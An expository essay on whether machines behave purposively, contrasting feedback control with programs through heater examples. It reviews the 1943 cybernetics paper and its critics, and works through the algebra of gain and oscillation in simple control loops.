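# Purpose in machines and the difference between feedback control and computation

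## Feedback, programs and purposes

Purposive, or goal-directed, behaviour is behaviour directed at an outcome. A dog digging for a bone behaves purposively and a landslide does not, but machines are harder to classify because people disagree about what "directed at" requires. Some machines keep producing a result even when something interferes, as a heating system keeps a house warm on a cold night. Many machines also run programs. Someone who says that a machine has a goal may mean that it does either of these things, or both.

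Feedback and programs have separate histories. Devices that correct their own results go back at least to the third century BC, when a float valve in Alexandria kept water at a constant level. Around 1620 Cornelis Drebbel, a Dutch inventor working in England, built a thermostat for a chicken incubator. Machines that work through a planned sequence include the striking clocks of nineteenth-century factories and schools and, later, the electronic computers of the 1940s. AI systems run on computers, and people constantly talk about their goals, so it matters whether such talk is based on feedback, programs or neither.

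### Three heaters

Suppose three identical rooms have identical electric heaters, and each owner wants the room to be at 20 °C. The only difference is what switches each heater on and off.

A timer controls one of the heaters. Its dial turns once a day, and pins on the rim close the switch at six in the morning and open it at eight. The heater runs for those two hours whatever the weather, even if someone leaves a window open, so the room may reach 24 °C on a mild morning and 15 °C on a frosty one.

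Another has a thermostat built from a bimetallic strip, which is two metals bonded together. One metal expands more than the other as it warms, so the strip bends. When the room cools, the strip bends until it closes an electrical contact and turns the heater on. When the room warms, the strip bends back and breaks the contact. A knob changes the temperature at which this happens. A small magnet usually holds the contact a little past the switching point to keep the switch from chattering, so the room's temperature drifts up and down by a degree or two. If someone opens a window, the room cools faster and the heater stays on for longer.

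The last heater has a thermostat run by a microchip. Its sensor is a thermistor, a component whose electrical resistance changes with temperature. A circuit converts the resistance into a number, and the chip compares it with a target stored in its memory. If the reading is more than half a degree below the target, the chip switches the heater on. If it is more than half a degree above, the chip switches the heater off. Otherwise, the chip leaves the heater as it is. It repeats this every second. Someone in the room would have trouble telling which of the two thermostats was controlling the heater.

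Engineers have terms for what the thermostats do and the timer doesn't. The *controlled variable* is the quantity that a feedback system senses and keeps near a set value, here the temperature at the sensor. The set value, 20 °C, is the *reference value* or set point. The *error* is the difference between the reference value and the sensed value, so a reading of 18 °C gives an error of two degrees. A *disturbance* is an outside influence that would move the controlled variable if the system did not act, such as a frost, an open window or a room full of guests. In *negative feedback*, which both thermostats use, a measured error drives action that reduces the error. The thermostats work in a *closed loop*, meaning that they sense the results of their action and those results affect what they do next. The timer works in an *open loop*, because its switch receives no information about the state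 of the room.

A loop is closed only if the machine senses the results of its own action. Imagine a heater that comes on whenever a thermometer in the garden reads below 5 °C. It responds to the weather, and on most days it will do better than the timer. But warming the room does not warm the garden, so the heating never affects the thermometer, and the loop is still open.

A closed loop also does not need to sense the disturbances it counteracts. *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose*, a chapter of Gary Cziko's book *The Things We Do*, gives the example of a car's cruise control, which cannot detect a hill, a headwind, a heavy trailer or a fouled spark plug. It senses only the car's speed, yet it holds that speed fairly well. The chapter concludes that a control system controls what it senses, not what it does. The driver can predict when the car will arrive but not how much fuel it will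 burn, because fuel use has to vary with the disturbances. Similarly, the owner of the thermostat knows roughly how warm the room will be next week but not what the electricity will cost, while the owner of the timer can calculate the cost exactly but has to guess the temperature.

### Programs and computation

A *program* is a stored set of instructions that determines which operation a machine performs next, given its state and input. The microchip plainly has one. Whether a dial with pins has one depends on how strictly one defines "instructions", but the older engineering usage includes it. An article in Communications of the ACM traces the word from "programme clocks", which an owner could set to strike at chosen times, to "program devices" in washing machines and paper-cutting machines. In those trades, a program was the automatic execution of a sequence of operations. A digital timer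 with coded instructions could replace the dial and give the room the same two hours of heat.

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, gives the classic description of a programmed computer. The machine has a store, which holds data and a table of instructions; an executive unit, which carries out single operations such as adding two numbers; and a control, which takes the instructions in the right order. This is usually the order in which they are stored, but some instructions send the machine to another place in the table, and some do so only on a condition, for instance if a certain position in the store contains 0. Conditional instructions let the machine repeat a few steps until a condition is met. Turing compares this to a mother who wants her son Tommy to call at the cobbler's each morning to see whether her shoes are ready. Instead of asking him every day, she puts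 up one notice in the hall that tells him to call for the shoes and to destroy the notice once he has brought them home.

*Computation* is a broader and more contested notion than running a program. Roughly, it is the rule-governed transformation of states that people treat as symbols or values. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems*, digital computers manipulate strings of discrete, clearly distinguishable states, while analog computers manipulate quantities that can vary continuously. An analog computer may have no program. In Communications of the ACM's *Where Code Comes From*, the historians Thomas Haigh and Mark Priestley describe early twentieth-century differential analyzers and gun-control systems, which represented changing quantities as voltages or turning shafts. Each part did a single job throughout the calculation. Because no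 part followed instructions, Haigh and Priestley hold that the idea of a program does not apply to these machines.

Some definitions of computation are so broad that almost everything qualifies. On what philosophers call the simple mapping account, a physical system computes if someone can pair its states with the states in a computational description so that the changes match. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a rock warming in the morning sun. If someone labels its successive temperatures 0, 1, 0, 1, the rock counts as having computed an alternating series. Stricter accounts exclude the rock, for example by requiring that each state cause the next (here the sun causes the changes) or that the system be a mechanism whose function is to process such states by rule.

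Whether the bimetallic strip in a thermostat computes anything is disputed. *When does a control system compute?* (2026) holds that all control systems contain computation, although not all of them are computers, which implies that the strip computes something when it bends. A narrower definition of computation would exclude the strip. Under either definition, the thermostat contains no stored list of instructions, so "program" is a better word than "computation" for sorting machines into kinds.

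### Two meanings of "control"

Turing's "control" differs from a thermostat's control of temperature. A thermostat controls a variable, temperature, by keeping it at or near a reference value despite disturbances, and *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose* uses "control" in this technical sense. Turing's word concerns sequence, and programmers still use the term *flow of control* for the order in which a computer carries out a program's instructions. A computer can have an intricate flow of control without keeping anything at a steady value, as when it prints a payroll.

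A single machine may need both kinds of control. The University of Auckland's *What is control?* describes both in the steam engine, where a governor holds the speed steady and the valve gear opens and closes the cylinder's ports at the right moments.

The word "loop" has the same problem. A loop in a program is a series of instructions that the machine repeats. Haigh and Priestley strongly suspect that the term comes from the Harvard Mark I, a 1940s computer whose operators glued the ends of a paper control tape together so that it would repeat. A feedback loop is a circle of causes, as when the heater warms the air, the air bends the strip, and the strip switches the heater on or off. The timer's dial goes round every day, but the timer is an open-loop device. Tommy's notice is a subtler case because it makes him repeat an action until a condition holds, which looks very like pursuing a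 goal. But his visits don't affect when the cobbler mends the shoes.

Engineers have some reason to merge the two senses of "control". FBSwiki's *Introduction*, from the companion site to a textbook on feedback by Karl Johan Åström and Richard Murray, defines control as the use of "algorithms and feedback" in engineered systems, and describes the basic loop as sensing, computation and actuation. This definition suits a field in which a digital processor often does the comparing, but it suits the present question less well because it assumes that control needs a program. The confusion is also old in the history of technology. In *Control in the History of Computing* (2011), the historian Gustav Sjöblom separates seven definitions of the word and warns colleagues to keep its literal and metaphorical uses apart.

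### The maker's purpose and the machine's

The makers of all the heaters, including the timer heater, meant them to warm rooms. That purpose belongs to the makers. A buyer may have a different purpose, such as drying paint.

A machine can serve a purpose without its own behaviour having one. People make clocks to tell the time, but the hands of an ordinary clock have no position that they move towards and would return to if pushed away, and a clock set ten minutes slow stays ten minutes slow. For a machine's own behaviour to have a purpose, the behaviour itself must be directed at some outcome, whatever its builders had in mind.

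What a thermostat does can differ from what its owner or maker wanted it to do. Suppose the owner hangs it beside a lamp, where the air is five degrees warmer than elsewhere. The thermostat holds the temperature at its sensor near the reference value of 20 °C as reliably as ever, but the rest of the room stays at 15 °C, so the owner doesn't get the warm room they wanted. Or suppose an electrician crosses two wires, so that the heater comes on when the room is too warm and goes off when it is too cold. The maker's purpose hasn't changed, but the thermostat's behaviour now drives the temperature away from 20 °C.

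A person chose the 20 °C, so one may object that the only real purpose here is the maker's or owner's. The origin of the reference value does mark a difference between machines and people. *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose* points out that an operator can raise or lower a cruise control's set speed with buttons, which a human driver doesn't have. A passenger can ask the driver to slow down, but the driver may speed up out of spite. The chapter nonetheless counts the cruise control's behaviour as purposeful, because it varies its action as needed to hold a sensed quantity steady. The origin of the number seems to make little difference to this, since a thermostat set to 20 °C by accident behaves exactly like one set there deliberately. It is a further question whether such behaviour is itself purposive or is only called so because of the purposes of the people around the machine.

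### One property without the other

The heaters differ in whether they work in a closed loop and whether they run a program. A falling stone does neither, so the heaters and the stone together cover all four combinations.

| | Runs a program | Runs no program |
|---|---|---|
| **Closed loop** | Thermostat run by a microchip | Thermostat built from a bimetallic strip |
| **No closed loop** | Programmed timer | Falling stone |

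A falling stone lacks negative feedback as defined here, because it has no sensor and no reference value. It would still meet FBSwiki's broader definition of feedback, which covers any connection in which two changing systems each influence the other. As the stone falls faster, the air resists it more, and that resistance limits its speed. The stone also has no program. Someone could label its successive heights with zeros and ones, as with the rock in the sun, but that would not put a stored instruction inside it.

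A thermostat's feedback loop and its program can be removed independently. If the thermistor is disconnected from a microchip thermostat and the chip is fed a constant reading of 18 °C, the program still compares two numbers every second, but the loop is open and the heater never goes off. If the chip and thermistor of a working thermostat are instead replaced with a bimetallic strip, the program is gone, but feedback still keeps the room near 20 °C. *When does a control system compute?* reaches a similar result for whole classes of machine: a control system need not be a computer, and much computing happens without continuous feedback against a known state, so not every computer is a control system.

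These differences in how the devices work do not settle which of them behave purposively. A 1943 proposal identified purpose with negative feedback, which would include both thermostats and exclude the timer. Identifying purpose with the program would include the timer and exclude the bimetallic strip, though the strip keeps the room at 20 °C and the timer does not. One could also require both properties, or something that no heater has. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), which sorts systems by the kind of agency they show, compares a thermostat with a scheduled automation rule, which resembles the timer. It gives the thermostat partial credit for feedback, because the thermostat senses the effect of its own switching, and gives the rule none. It classifies neither as an agent, since neither has what the paper calls revision; the thermostat only compares the temperature with its set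 point. Agency in that sense may well require more than purposive behaviour does, so this classification does not settle whether heaters behave purposively.

We therefore need to ask what makes a machine's behaviour purposive, and what we can learn about this from knowing that the machine runs a program.

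## The proposal that purpose is negative feedback

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), the physiologist Rosenblueth, the mathematician Wiener and the engineer Bigelow argued that science needs the concept of purpose and that some machines behave purposefully in the same sense as animals do. The seven-page essay contains no equations. It helped to found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, and philosophers still argue about it.

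### Wartime origins

The idea grew out of anti-aircraft gunnery. According to Malapi-Nelson (2015), in *Merging the Natural with the Artificial*, a shell took up to 20 seconds to reach the height of an enemy plane, and by then the plane might be two miles further on. In September 1940, during the air raids on Britain, the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote to Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research, and asked for some way to be of use (letter quoted in Galison, 1994, *The Ontology of the Enemy*). Wiener then worked with the engineer Julian Bigelow on a predictor, a device that would use a plane's tracked path to forecast where it would be when the shell arrived.

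The predictor was not a success, but Pickering explains in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as action that narrows the gap between an actual state and an intended one. For the gunners, this was the gap between the plane and the exploding shells. Wiener's friend Arturo Rosenblueth, a Mexican physiologist at Harvard Medical School, helped extend the idea to animals and people.

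### Four divisions of behaviour

Rosenblueth and colleagues ignore what is inside an object and study only its input, meaning any outside event that changes it, and its output, meaning any change it makes in its surroundings. This method lets them compare a torpedo with a cat, which have little in common inside. They define behaviour as any change of a thing in relation to its surroundings. Since that definition covers almost everything, they narrow it in four steps.

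The first step separates active from passive behaviour. In active behaviour, the object itself supplies the energy of its output. A thrown stone behaves passively. So does a soaring bird, because the energy that keeps it up remains in the air around it. An oil boiler with a full tank is active. An electric heater is harder to classify because its heat comes straight from the current supplied to it. It is active only if one counts the power supply as part of the object.

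"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" divides active behaviour into purposeful and purposeless. Behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". A goal is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in space or time, with another object or event. The paper rejects the view that all machines are purposeful. People design roulette wheels precisely to be purposeless. A clock's designer has a purpose, but the clock's movement has no final condition to reach. Someone can use a gun to hit a target or fire it at random, so hitting a target is not intrinsic to the gun's performance. The paper calls a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism intrinsically purposeful because it steers itself towards the ship.

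The third division concerns feedback, a word that engineers of the time used in two senses. In the broad sense, some of a machine's output returns to it as input. This includes positive feedback, found in some amplifiers, in which the returning signal has the same sign as the original and adds to it. Rosenblueth and colleagues use the narrower sense, negative feedback, in which an object's distance from its goal is the error that guides its behaviour. They call purposeful behaviour that works this way *teleological*, from the Greek word for an end. Their example of purposeful behaviour without feedback is a snake striking at a frog. The strike is so fast that nerve impulses probably have no time to travel from the eye to the brain and on to the muscles, so the snake cannot correct its aim once it has started.

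Finally, feedback behaviour may or may not involve prediction. An amoeba follows the source that attracts it, while a cat runs towards where the mouse will be. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" calls the cat's behaviour first-order prediction. Throwing a stone at a moving target is second-order, because the thrower must foresee the paths of both the target and the stone. Prediction also depends on the senses. A bloodhound following a trail does not predict, because it can judge distance from a smell but not time. The paper speculates that people may differ from other mammals partly in managing higher orders of prediction.

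Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow chose the word "teleological" knowing that it had a bad name. Explaining behavior by its goal had seemed to require a later event to cause an earlier one, as if a torpedo's explosion could turn its rudder earlier in the run. Feedback removes this difficulty, because the rudder's position depends on signals that the torpedo has already received. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation*, by Ernst von Glasersfeld, applies the same point to people. Someone looking for misplaced car keys is guided by past experience, not by a future event.

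### Overshoot and tremor

The essay's one piece of physiological evidence concerns feedback that goes wrong. Suppose a machine is chasing a moving light. When the light swings left, the machine turns after it but goes too far. The light is now on its right, and further off than before, so the machine turns back harder and overshoots by more. If each overshoot is 1.2 times the last, an error of 10 degrees grows to 12, then 14.4, then about 17, and the machine misses the light. If each overshoot is 0.8 times the last, the error shrinks to 8, then 6.4, and so on, and the machine settles on the light. Damping, which resists rapid swings, can turn the first case into the second. Without enough damping, corrections arrive at the wrong time and add to the error, so at some frequencies negative feedback becomes positive.

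Rosenblueth and colleagues saw the same pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. Such a patient shows no obvious disorder at rest, but when the patient tries to carry a glass of water from a table to the mouth, the hand swings more and more widely as it gets closer, and the water spills. The researchers suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement.

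The resemblance between the two kinds of wobble gave physiologists a definite hypothesis, though it does not prove that they have the same cause. It also makes it plausible that people need feedback to carry out some of their purposes. It gives less support to the idea that purpose *is* negative feedback. The patient still means to drink even though feedback no longer reduces the error in the hand's movement. If purpose consisted of working negative feedback in the arm, the patient would stop meaning to drink when that feedback failed.

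### Two tensions in the definition

"May be interpreted as directed" suggests that purpose depends on the observer, while "intrinsically purposeful" suggests that it is a property of the machine. If any interpretation were allowed, the torpedo would no longer differ from the clock, since anyone could interpret the timer on a heater as directed at a warm room.

The phrases "may be interpreted" and "intrinsically" are compatible if the observer has to test the interpretation. If a torpedo's purpose is to hit a particular ship, it should turn when the ship turns and return to course after a current pushes it aside. If the timer's own purpose were to keep the room warm, it would leave the heater on longer when someone opened a window, but it doesn't. On this reading, "may be interpreted" describes how an observer discovers a purpose, and "intrinsically" means that the purpose shows in the machine's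 own performance and is not just its user's. The paper's view of human action fits this reading. It calls the purpose of a voluntary act a physiological fact, not a matter of arbitrary interpretation, and notes that a person who reaches for a glass chooses the result, not which muscles contract or in what order.

The test above works for purposeful behaviour that uses feedback, but not for purposeful behaviour without it. One of the essay's examples of purpose without feedback is a machine set to strike a luminous object, although the machine cannot detect light. A gun aimed at a lamp fits this description, yet the essay uses a gun earlier as an example of a machine whose performance is not purposeful. Moving the lamp would not change where the bullet goes, so the test finds no purpose in the gun, and the lamp is relevant only because someone aimed the gun at it. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms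 as Agents*, argues more generally that the essay never makes sense of the difference between a thing's own purposes and those that others give it, and that it inherited this ambiguity from earlier American psychologists and philosophers who studied purpose through behaviour.

The other, more direct tension is that the classification includes purposeful behaviour without feedback, but "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" also states that "All purposeful behavior may be considered to require negative feed-back", because an object needs signals from its goal at some time to reach it. Nahas attributes the apparent contradiction to two uses of "feedback". In the first, a signal from the goal starts the behaviour, as when a snake sees a frog before it strikes. In the second, which applies to teleological behaviour, signals from the goal keep correcting the behaviour.

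That is probably the intended meaning, but it stretches the word "feedback" too far. A signal that arrives only before the action cannot carry information about the action's results. The heater with its thermometer in the garden has the same limitation, so its loop is open. The blind machine aimed at a light does not receive even an earlier signal, since only the person who aimed it saw the light. The snake could be said to have feedback if we consider the whole hunt. If it misses, sees where the frog has gone and strikes again, the results of one strike affect the next, and the loop closes over several strikes. A snake that strikes only once would still be a problem for the proposal.

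The text clearly identifies *teleological* behaviour with behaviour under negative feedback, and the authors say they restricted the word to make it precise. The text also supports the broader claim that all purpose is negative feedback, but only if "feedback" covers any signal from a goal at any time. Under a stricter definition, the claim conflicts with the authors' own classification, which includes a class of purposeful behaviour without feedback, and anyone who keeps the claim has to give up that class.

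### The exchange with Taylor

Seven years later Richard Taylor, a philosopher at Brown University, attacked almost every step of the argument. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, Taylor (1950) first objects that if behaviour is change in relation to surroundings, a perfectly still object behaves whenever other things move around it. This does little harm to the theory, because Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow admitted that the definition was too broad to be useful alone, and their next step excludes objects that supply no energy, such as a boulder in a stream.

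"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" describes a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches a "definite correlation" with something else, but never defines "correlation". Taylor notes that two things are ordinarily correlated if they stand in some mutual relation. Every process that ends leaves its object in some relation to other things. A car that runs out of petrol stops at a definite distance from the nearest church, but nobody would call that distance the car's goal. Taylor also considers a stricter meaning, a constant relation between kinds of things, and holds that it would not affect the argument.

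He concluded that it is hard to identify the goal of a lifeless object's behaviour without tacitly bringing in human purposes. We say the torpedo's goal is to hit the ship because we know why navies build torpedoes. From its behaviour alone, one might equally say its goal is to destroy itself or to make a loud noise.

Taylor thought that adding feedback did not help. He described negative feedback as an arrangement in which the effects of an object's behaviour act back on the object to oppose that behaviour. Malapi-Nelson recounts Taylor's counterexample, a torpedo that a ship tows by a rope tied to its nose. If a wave knocks the torpedo aside, the rope pulls it back into line, and it may eventually reach the ship. The torpedo would seem to qualify as a teleological machine, so Taylor thought that the new use of "teleological" only superficially resembled the philosophers' use.

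The 1943 classification can exclude this torpedo because the ship supplies the energy that moves it. Its behaviour is therefore passive, and the classification considers purpose only for active behaviour. A homing torpedo, by contrast, receives a faint signal from the ship and uses its own fuel to turn. The objection about goals is harder to answer. Moving the church would show that it is not the car's goal, since the car would stop in the same place, whereas the torpedo changes course if the ship moves. But this test cannot show whether the torpedo's goal is to hit the ship or to make a loud noise, because the same steering leads to both. That would require a case in which only one of them happens, such as a silent collision, and even then it is unclear what behaviour would show which was the goal.

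Rosenblueth and Wiener replied the same year in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, complaining that Taylor seemed to object to almost everything in their paper. They dismissed some of the objections as verbal. According to Malapi-Nelson, they also thought Taylor relied on an outdated, Newtonian picture of causes that did not suit complex systems. That may be a fair complaint about physics, but it doesn't settle which of a machine's many effects is its goal.

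Their best argument used a car that follows a man along a road, clearly in order to run him down. *The Engineering of Purpose*, another chapter of Cziko's *The Things We Do*, quotes their question about what important difference it makes to the analysis of the car's behaviour whether a human being drives it or mechanical senses and controls do. If the man dodges left, the car swerves left in either case. Anyone who calls the behaviour purposive with a driver but not without one must base the distinction on something other than the car's movements. The example is less helpful for showing how to identify goals, because its description already includes the purpose.

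Rosenblueth and Wiener also changed their scheme. According to Nahas, they now allowed passive behaviour to be purposeful, such as the movement of a compass needle or a weighted roulette wheel. It is easy to see why they wanted to include the needle, since it returns to north after someone pushes it away. But the Earth's magnetic field supplies the force that turns it, much as the ship supplies the force that pulls Taylor's torpedo. If passive behaviour can be purposeful, the torpedo on the rope can no longer be excluded because its energy comes from the ship. They could still deny that the rope provides feedback, but they would then need a clear account of what feedback is. In *Some Problems with the Concept of ‘Feedback’* (1971), Wimsatt complained that this basic concept had still not received the critical attention it deserved.

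In a rejoinder, Taylor accepted that he should have offered his own account. He proposed that behaviour is purposive when the agent wants some future state of affairs, believes that the behaviour will help bring it about, and behaves accordingly. The desire and the belief may be tacit. For example, a man whose chair collapses had believed that it would hold him, although he never thought about it. Taylor also pointed out that people can usually tell what they are trying to do without watching their own behaviour. He added that the cybernetic thesis was not new, since the philosopher Ralph Barton Perry had discussed a very similar one in 1917, using examples that included the thermostat and the steam-engine governor.

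On Taylor's account, the torpedo has no goal because it has no desires or beliefs. The purposes belong to the sailors. For a person, the content of the desire settles whether the aim is to sink a ship or to make a noise. But the account leaves open what a desire or belief is. Allowing tacit desires and beliefs makes this question harder, because the evidence that the man had a tacit belief about the chair is that he sat down on it. Rosenblueth and Wiener could ask why similar evidence should not show that a machine has tacit beliefs too. To answer them, Taylor would need a further difference between the man and the machine, and the three conditions do not supply one.

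### Executing a purpose and having one

In a 1953 critique of cybernetics, the philosopher Hans Jonas distinguished having a purpose from executing one. If a human pilot sits inside a torpedo and steers it into a ship, the purpose is the pilot's, and the torpedo is only the instrument. A mechanism that detects the ship and moves the rudder could do the pilot's job, but for Jonas it would not acquire the pilot's purpose. It would be one more part of the instrument. Nor, in his view, would the torpedo as a whole acquire a purpose just because its parts worked together without a human inside.

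On this view, the torpedo has no needs or concerns. An animal looks for food because it must eat to survive, and it feels hunger. Nothing is at stake for the torpedo, which explodes if it hits its target and sinks if it misses. Jonas therefore thinks that a feedback loop between sensing and moving may be necessary but cannot be sufficient for an animal's purposes.

Jonas uses almost the same thought experiment as Rosenblueth and Wiener, replacing a human being at the controls with a mechanism, but he reaches the opposite conclusion. Rosenblueth and Wiener hold that the behaviour is the same, so we should analyse its purpose in the same way. Jonas holds that the replacement removes the person who had the purpose. The thought experiment cannot settle the disagreement, because each side already has a view about whether purpose belongs to the behaviour or to the one who cares about the result.

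Nahas largely sides with Jonas, arguing that a purpose given to a thing from outside depends on somebody who has purposes of their own, so not every purpose can come from a designer or user. This is a good argument, but it does not show that a designed thing can never have purposes of its own. That would take a further argument about what designed things lack, which Jonas says is need.

Need marks an important difference between an animal and a torpedo, and it may matter a great deal to whether anything can go well or badly for a machine. But behaviour may not have to serve a need to be directed at an outcome. A taxi driver taking a stranger to the airport adjusts to every closed road and traffic jam. The driver may not care whether the passenger catches the plane, but the driving is plainly directed at getting to the airport. Jonas could answer that the driver needs the fare. That is a need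 for money, however, and we cannot infer from it that the car is heading for the airport. To find that out, we have to look at how the driving responds to obstacles or at what the driver intends.

### A search for something that does not exist

Israel Scheffler, an American philosopher, raised a different problem in *Thoughts on Teleology* in 1958. Under the 1943 definitions, a goal involves a relation to an object or event outside the behaving object, and feedback consists of signals from the goal. But people often look for things that aren't there. An alchemist may spend years searching for the philosopher's stone. The stone doesn't exist, so it sends no signals and the alchemist can never reach any relation to it. The definitions imply that the search has no goal, although it is as clearly purposive as a search that succeeds.

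Part of the problem is logical. An alchemist can look for the philosopher's stone even if it doesn't exist, but she can't receive signals from it unless it does. So "she is looking for the stone" can't mean "she is receiving signals from the stone." The signals she receives from her furnace and flasks don't solve the problem, because she isn't looking for those.

A thermostat suggests a way out, because it compares the temperature it senses with its own setting and needs no signal from a goal object. If it is set to 20 °C but the heater is too weak to warm the room above 17 °C, the thermostat keeps the heater on. In the same way, someone searching for keys compares what they see with what they want to see, and keeps searching while the two differ, even if the keys fell down a drain an hour ago. The American control theorist William Powers later built a theory of behaviour on this comparison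 between a perception and an internal reference.

This reply removes the logical problem, because the reference can exist when the object sought does not. It also abandons part of the 1943 method, because Rosenblueth and colleagues wanted to study purpose without looking inside the machine or organism, and the reply puts the goal there. An observer can still learn about the goal from behaviour, but only by inference.

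The thermostat's kind of feedback is also hard to apply to a search. A thermostat's error shrinks as its heater warms the room, but someone opening drawers to look for keys is no nearer to having them after the fifth drawer than after the first. The remaining error gives the person a reason to go on but doesn't indicate where to look next. The person needs something else to decide that, such as a memory of which drawers are empty or a guess about where keys usually end up.

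The searcher's reference also has to specify more than a thermostat's. The thermostat needs only a setting on the same scale as its sensor, while the searcher has to be able to recognise keys. Two people may turn out their pockets in the same way, one looking for keys and the other for a coin. They differ in what would make them stop, which an observer could find out by handing each of them a set of keys.

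## How a feedback controller keeps to its goal

A thermostat compares the temperature at its sensor with a reference value and acts on the difference. Simple algebra shows why this keeps a room near 20 °C even though the thermostat cannot sense the weather, and when it fails to.

### The steady state of a simple loop

The heaters considered so far were either on or off. Suppose instead that a heater's output can vary smoothly. Let d be the temperature at which the room would settle without heating, o the number of degrees by which the heater raises it, and p the temperature at the sensor. Then

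p = o + d

The controller makes the output proportional to the error, which is the reference value r minus p:

o = G(r − p)

G is the *loop gain*, which measures how strongly the loop counteracts an error in one trip round it. Both equations hold at once, so we can substitute the second into the first and solve for p:

p = (Gr + d)/(1 + G)

Suppose r = 20 and G = 99. On a night when the unheated room would be at −10 °C, p = (1980 − 10)/100 = 19.7. The error is 0.3 degrees, so the heater supplies 99 × 0.3 = 29.7 degrees of warming. On a colder night, when the unheated room would be at −15 °C, p = 19.65 and o = 34.65. Weather that is five degrees colder therefore lowers the room temperature by only 0.05 degrees.

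An open-loop heater set to supply 30 degrees of warming does slightly better than the thermostat on the first night, because 30 − 10 is exactly 20. But on the second night the room falls to 15 °C.

The thermostat's output changes in the opposite direction to the disturbance and by almost the same amount. Solving the same equations for o gives o = G(r − d)/(1 + G), which is close to r − d when G is large. For every degree that the weather takes from the room, the heater puts back 0.99 of a degree. It must do so to keep the temperature steady, because nothing else offsets the cold. The thermostat produces the right amount of heat by multiplying the small remaining error by 99, without measuring the cold or calculating how much heat the night requires.

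A controller could measure the disturbance instead of using a feedback loop. For example, a heater with its thermometer in the garden could be calibrated to supply exactly 20 − d degrees. If guests then warm the room by three degrees, the garden thermometer does not register the change and the room rises to 23 °C, while the thermostat-controlled room rises only from 19.7 to 19.73 °C. If the heating element ages and delivers a tenth less heat, the garden-controlled room drops to 17 °C and the thermostat-controlled room to 19.67 °C. Harold Black, the telephone engineer who worked out the theory of stable negative feedback at Bell Laboratories in the late 1920s, was first interested in feedback's tolerance of poor components because he wanted to build reliable amplifiers from unreliable parts.

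Powers points out in *Living Control Systems* that doubling a controller's sensitivity roughly halves the error and leaves the action almost unchanged. If G rises from 99 to 199, the error on the first night falls from 0.3 to 0.15 degrees, while the output rises only from 29.7 to 29.85.

Some error remains however large G is, because this controller supplies heat only when there is an error. Engineers can remove the error by using a controller that keeps raising its output while the room is too cold and keeps lowering it while the room is too warm. The output can then hold steady only when the error is zero.

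### Delay and oscillation

The equations above describe a loop that has already settled. In such a loop, a higher gain means a smaller error, but engineers limit the gain because a loop with too much may never settle.

Suppose the controller reads the temperature once a minute and immediately sets the heater to G times the error. The night turns colder, the room drops to 14.7 °C, and the controller responds to the error of 5.3 degrees with 525 degrees of heating. At the next reading the room is far too hot, and the controller responds with thousands of degrees of cooling. Each swing is 99 times as large as the last.

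Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, analyses a remedy. At each step, the output moves only a fraction K of the way from its current value towards the value that the error calls for. The gap between the output and its steady value then changes at each step by a factor of 1 − K(1 + G). With G = 99, the room's temperature at four successive readings would be:

| K | Factor | Temperatures (°C) | Result |
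|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.5 | 14.7, 17.2, 18.4, 19.0 | Settles gradually |
| 0.01 | 0 | 14.7, 19.65, 19.65, 19.65 | Settles in one step |
| 0.015 | −0.5 | 14.7, 22.1, 18.4, 20.3 | Overshoots, then settles |
| 0.02 | −1 | 14.7, 24.6, 14.7, 24.6 | Swings for ever |
| 0.03 | −2 | 14.7, 29.6, −0.2, 59.3 | Swings ever more widely |

After the last reading shown, the controller with K = 0.03 would call for cooling. An ordinary heater cannot cool, so it would switch between full power and off. The swings persist or grow once K reaches 2/(1 + G), so a controller with a higher gain must correct more gradually. A long delay between acting and sensing causes the same problem, because the controller keeps correcting an error that its earlier action has already removed. The machine that chased a moving light in the 1943 essay overshot for this reason. Factors of −1.2 and −0.8 would give the growing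 and shrinking swings described there, respectively.

Powers recalls that a well-known cyberneticist, summing up a series of conferences on the subject, said that any loop with a gain above one must run away. That is true of a controller that makes its whole correction in one step. But with a small enough K, the loop settles at the temperature the algebra gives.

### Controlling what is sensed

In the heating example, the colder night changed the heater's output by almost five degrees and the sensed temperature by a twentieth of a degree. Powers, like the chapter on cruise control, concludes that a system controls its input and not its output. He explains that engineers often say the opposite because designers make sure the sensor's reading depends only on the effect the customer wants. Holding the reading steady then holds that effect steady, and people call the effect "the output". But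 controlling the reading does not always control the effect. The thermostat beside a lamp goes on controlling its reading while the room stays cold.

Powers blames much of the confusion in psychology on a diagram of a control system in Wiener's *Cybernetics* (1948). An arrow labelled "input" enters from the left and meets a feedback arrow at a subtractor, and the difference between the two drives the output. This input is the reference signal, the equivalent of the knob on a thermostat, but psychologists and biologists naturally took it to be a stimulus reaching the senses. The sensory input belongs on the other side of the diagram, where the feedback path branches off from the output. Wiener also left out the disturbances. Someone who misreads the diagram sees an organism that reacts to stimuli, with some feedback added.

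Engineers draw the reference signal as an input because a person operates the machine by setting it. According to Powers, processes inside an organism set its reference signals, and no one can set them from outside. He writes that "another name for a natural reference signal is purpose." In his account, an observer can learn about these signals only from the states the organism maintains.

In a simple laboratory task, an experimenter asks someone to keep a moving cursor level with a fixed line on a screen, and records the distance between them as the person's error. But the person could as easily hold the cursor an inch above the line, as a pilot who wants to descend can hold the artificial horizon off its centre mark. The experimenter would then record a large error even though the cursor was where the person wanted it. Experimenters avoid this by telling people where to hold the cursor,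 and Powers complains that the analysis then leaves out the person's ability to choose a reference position.

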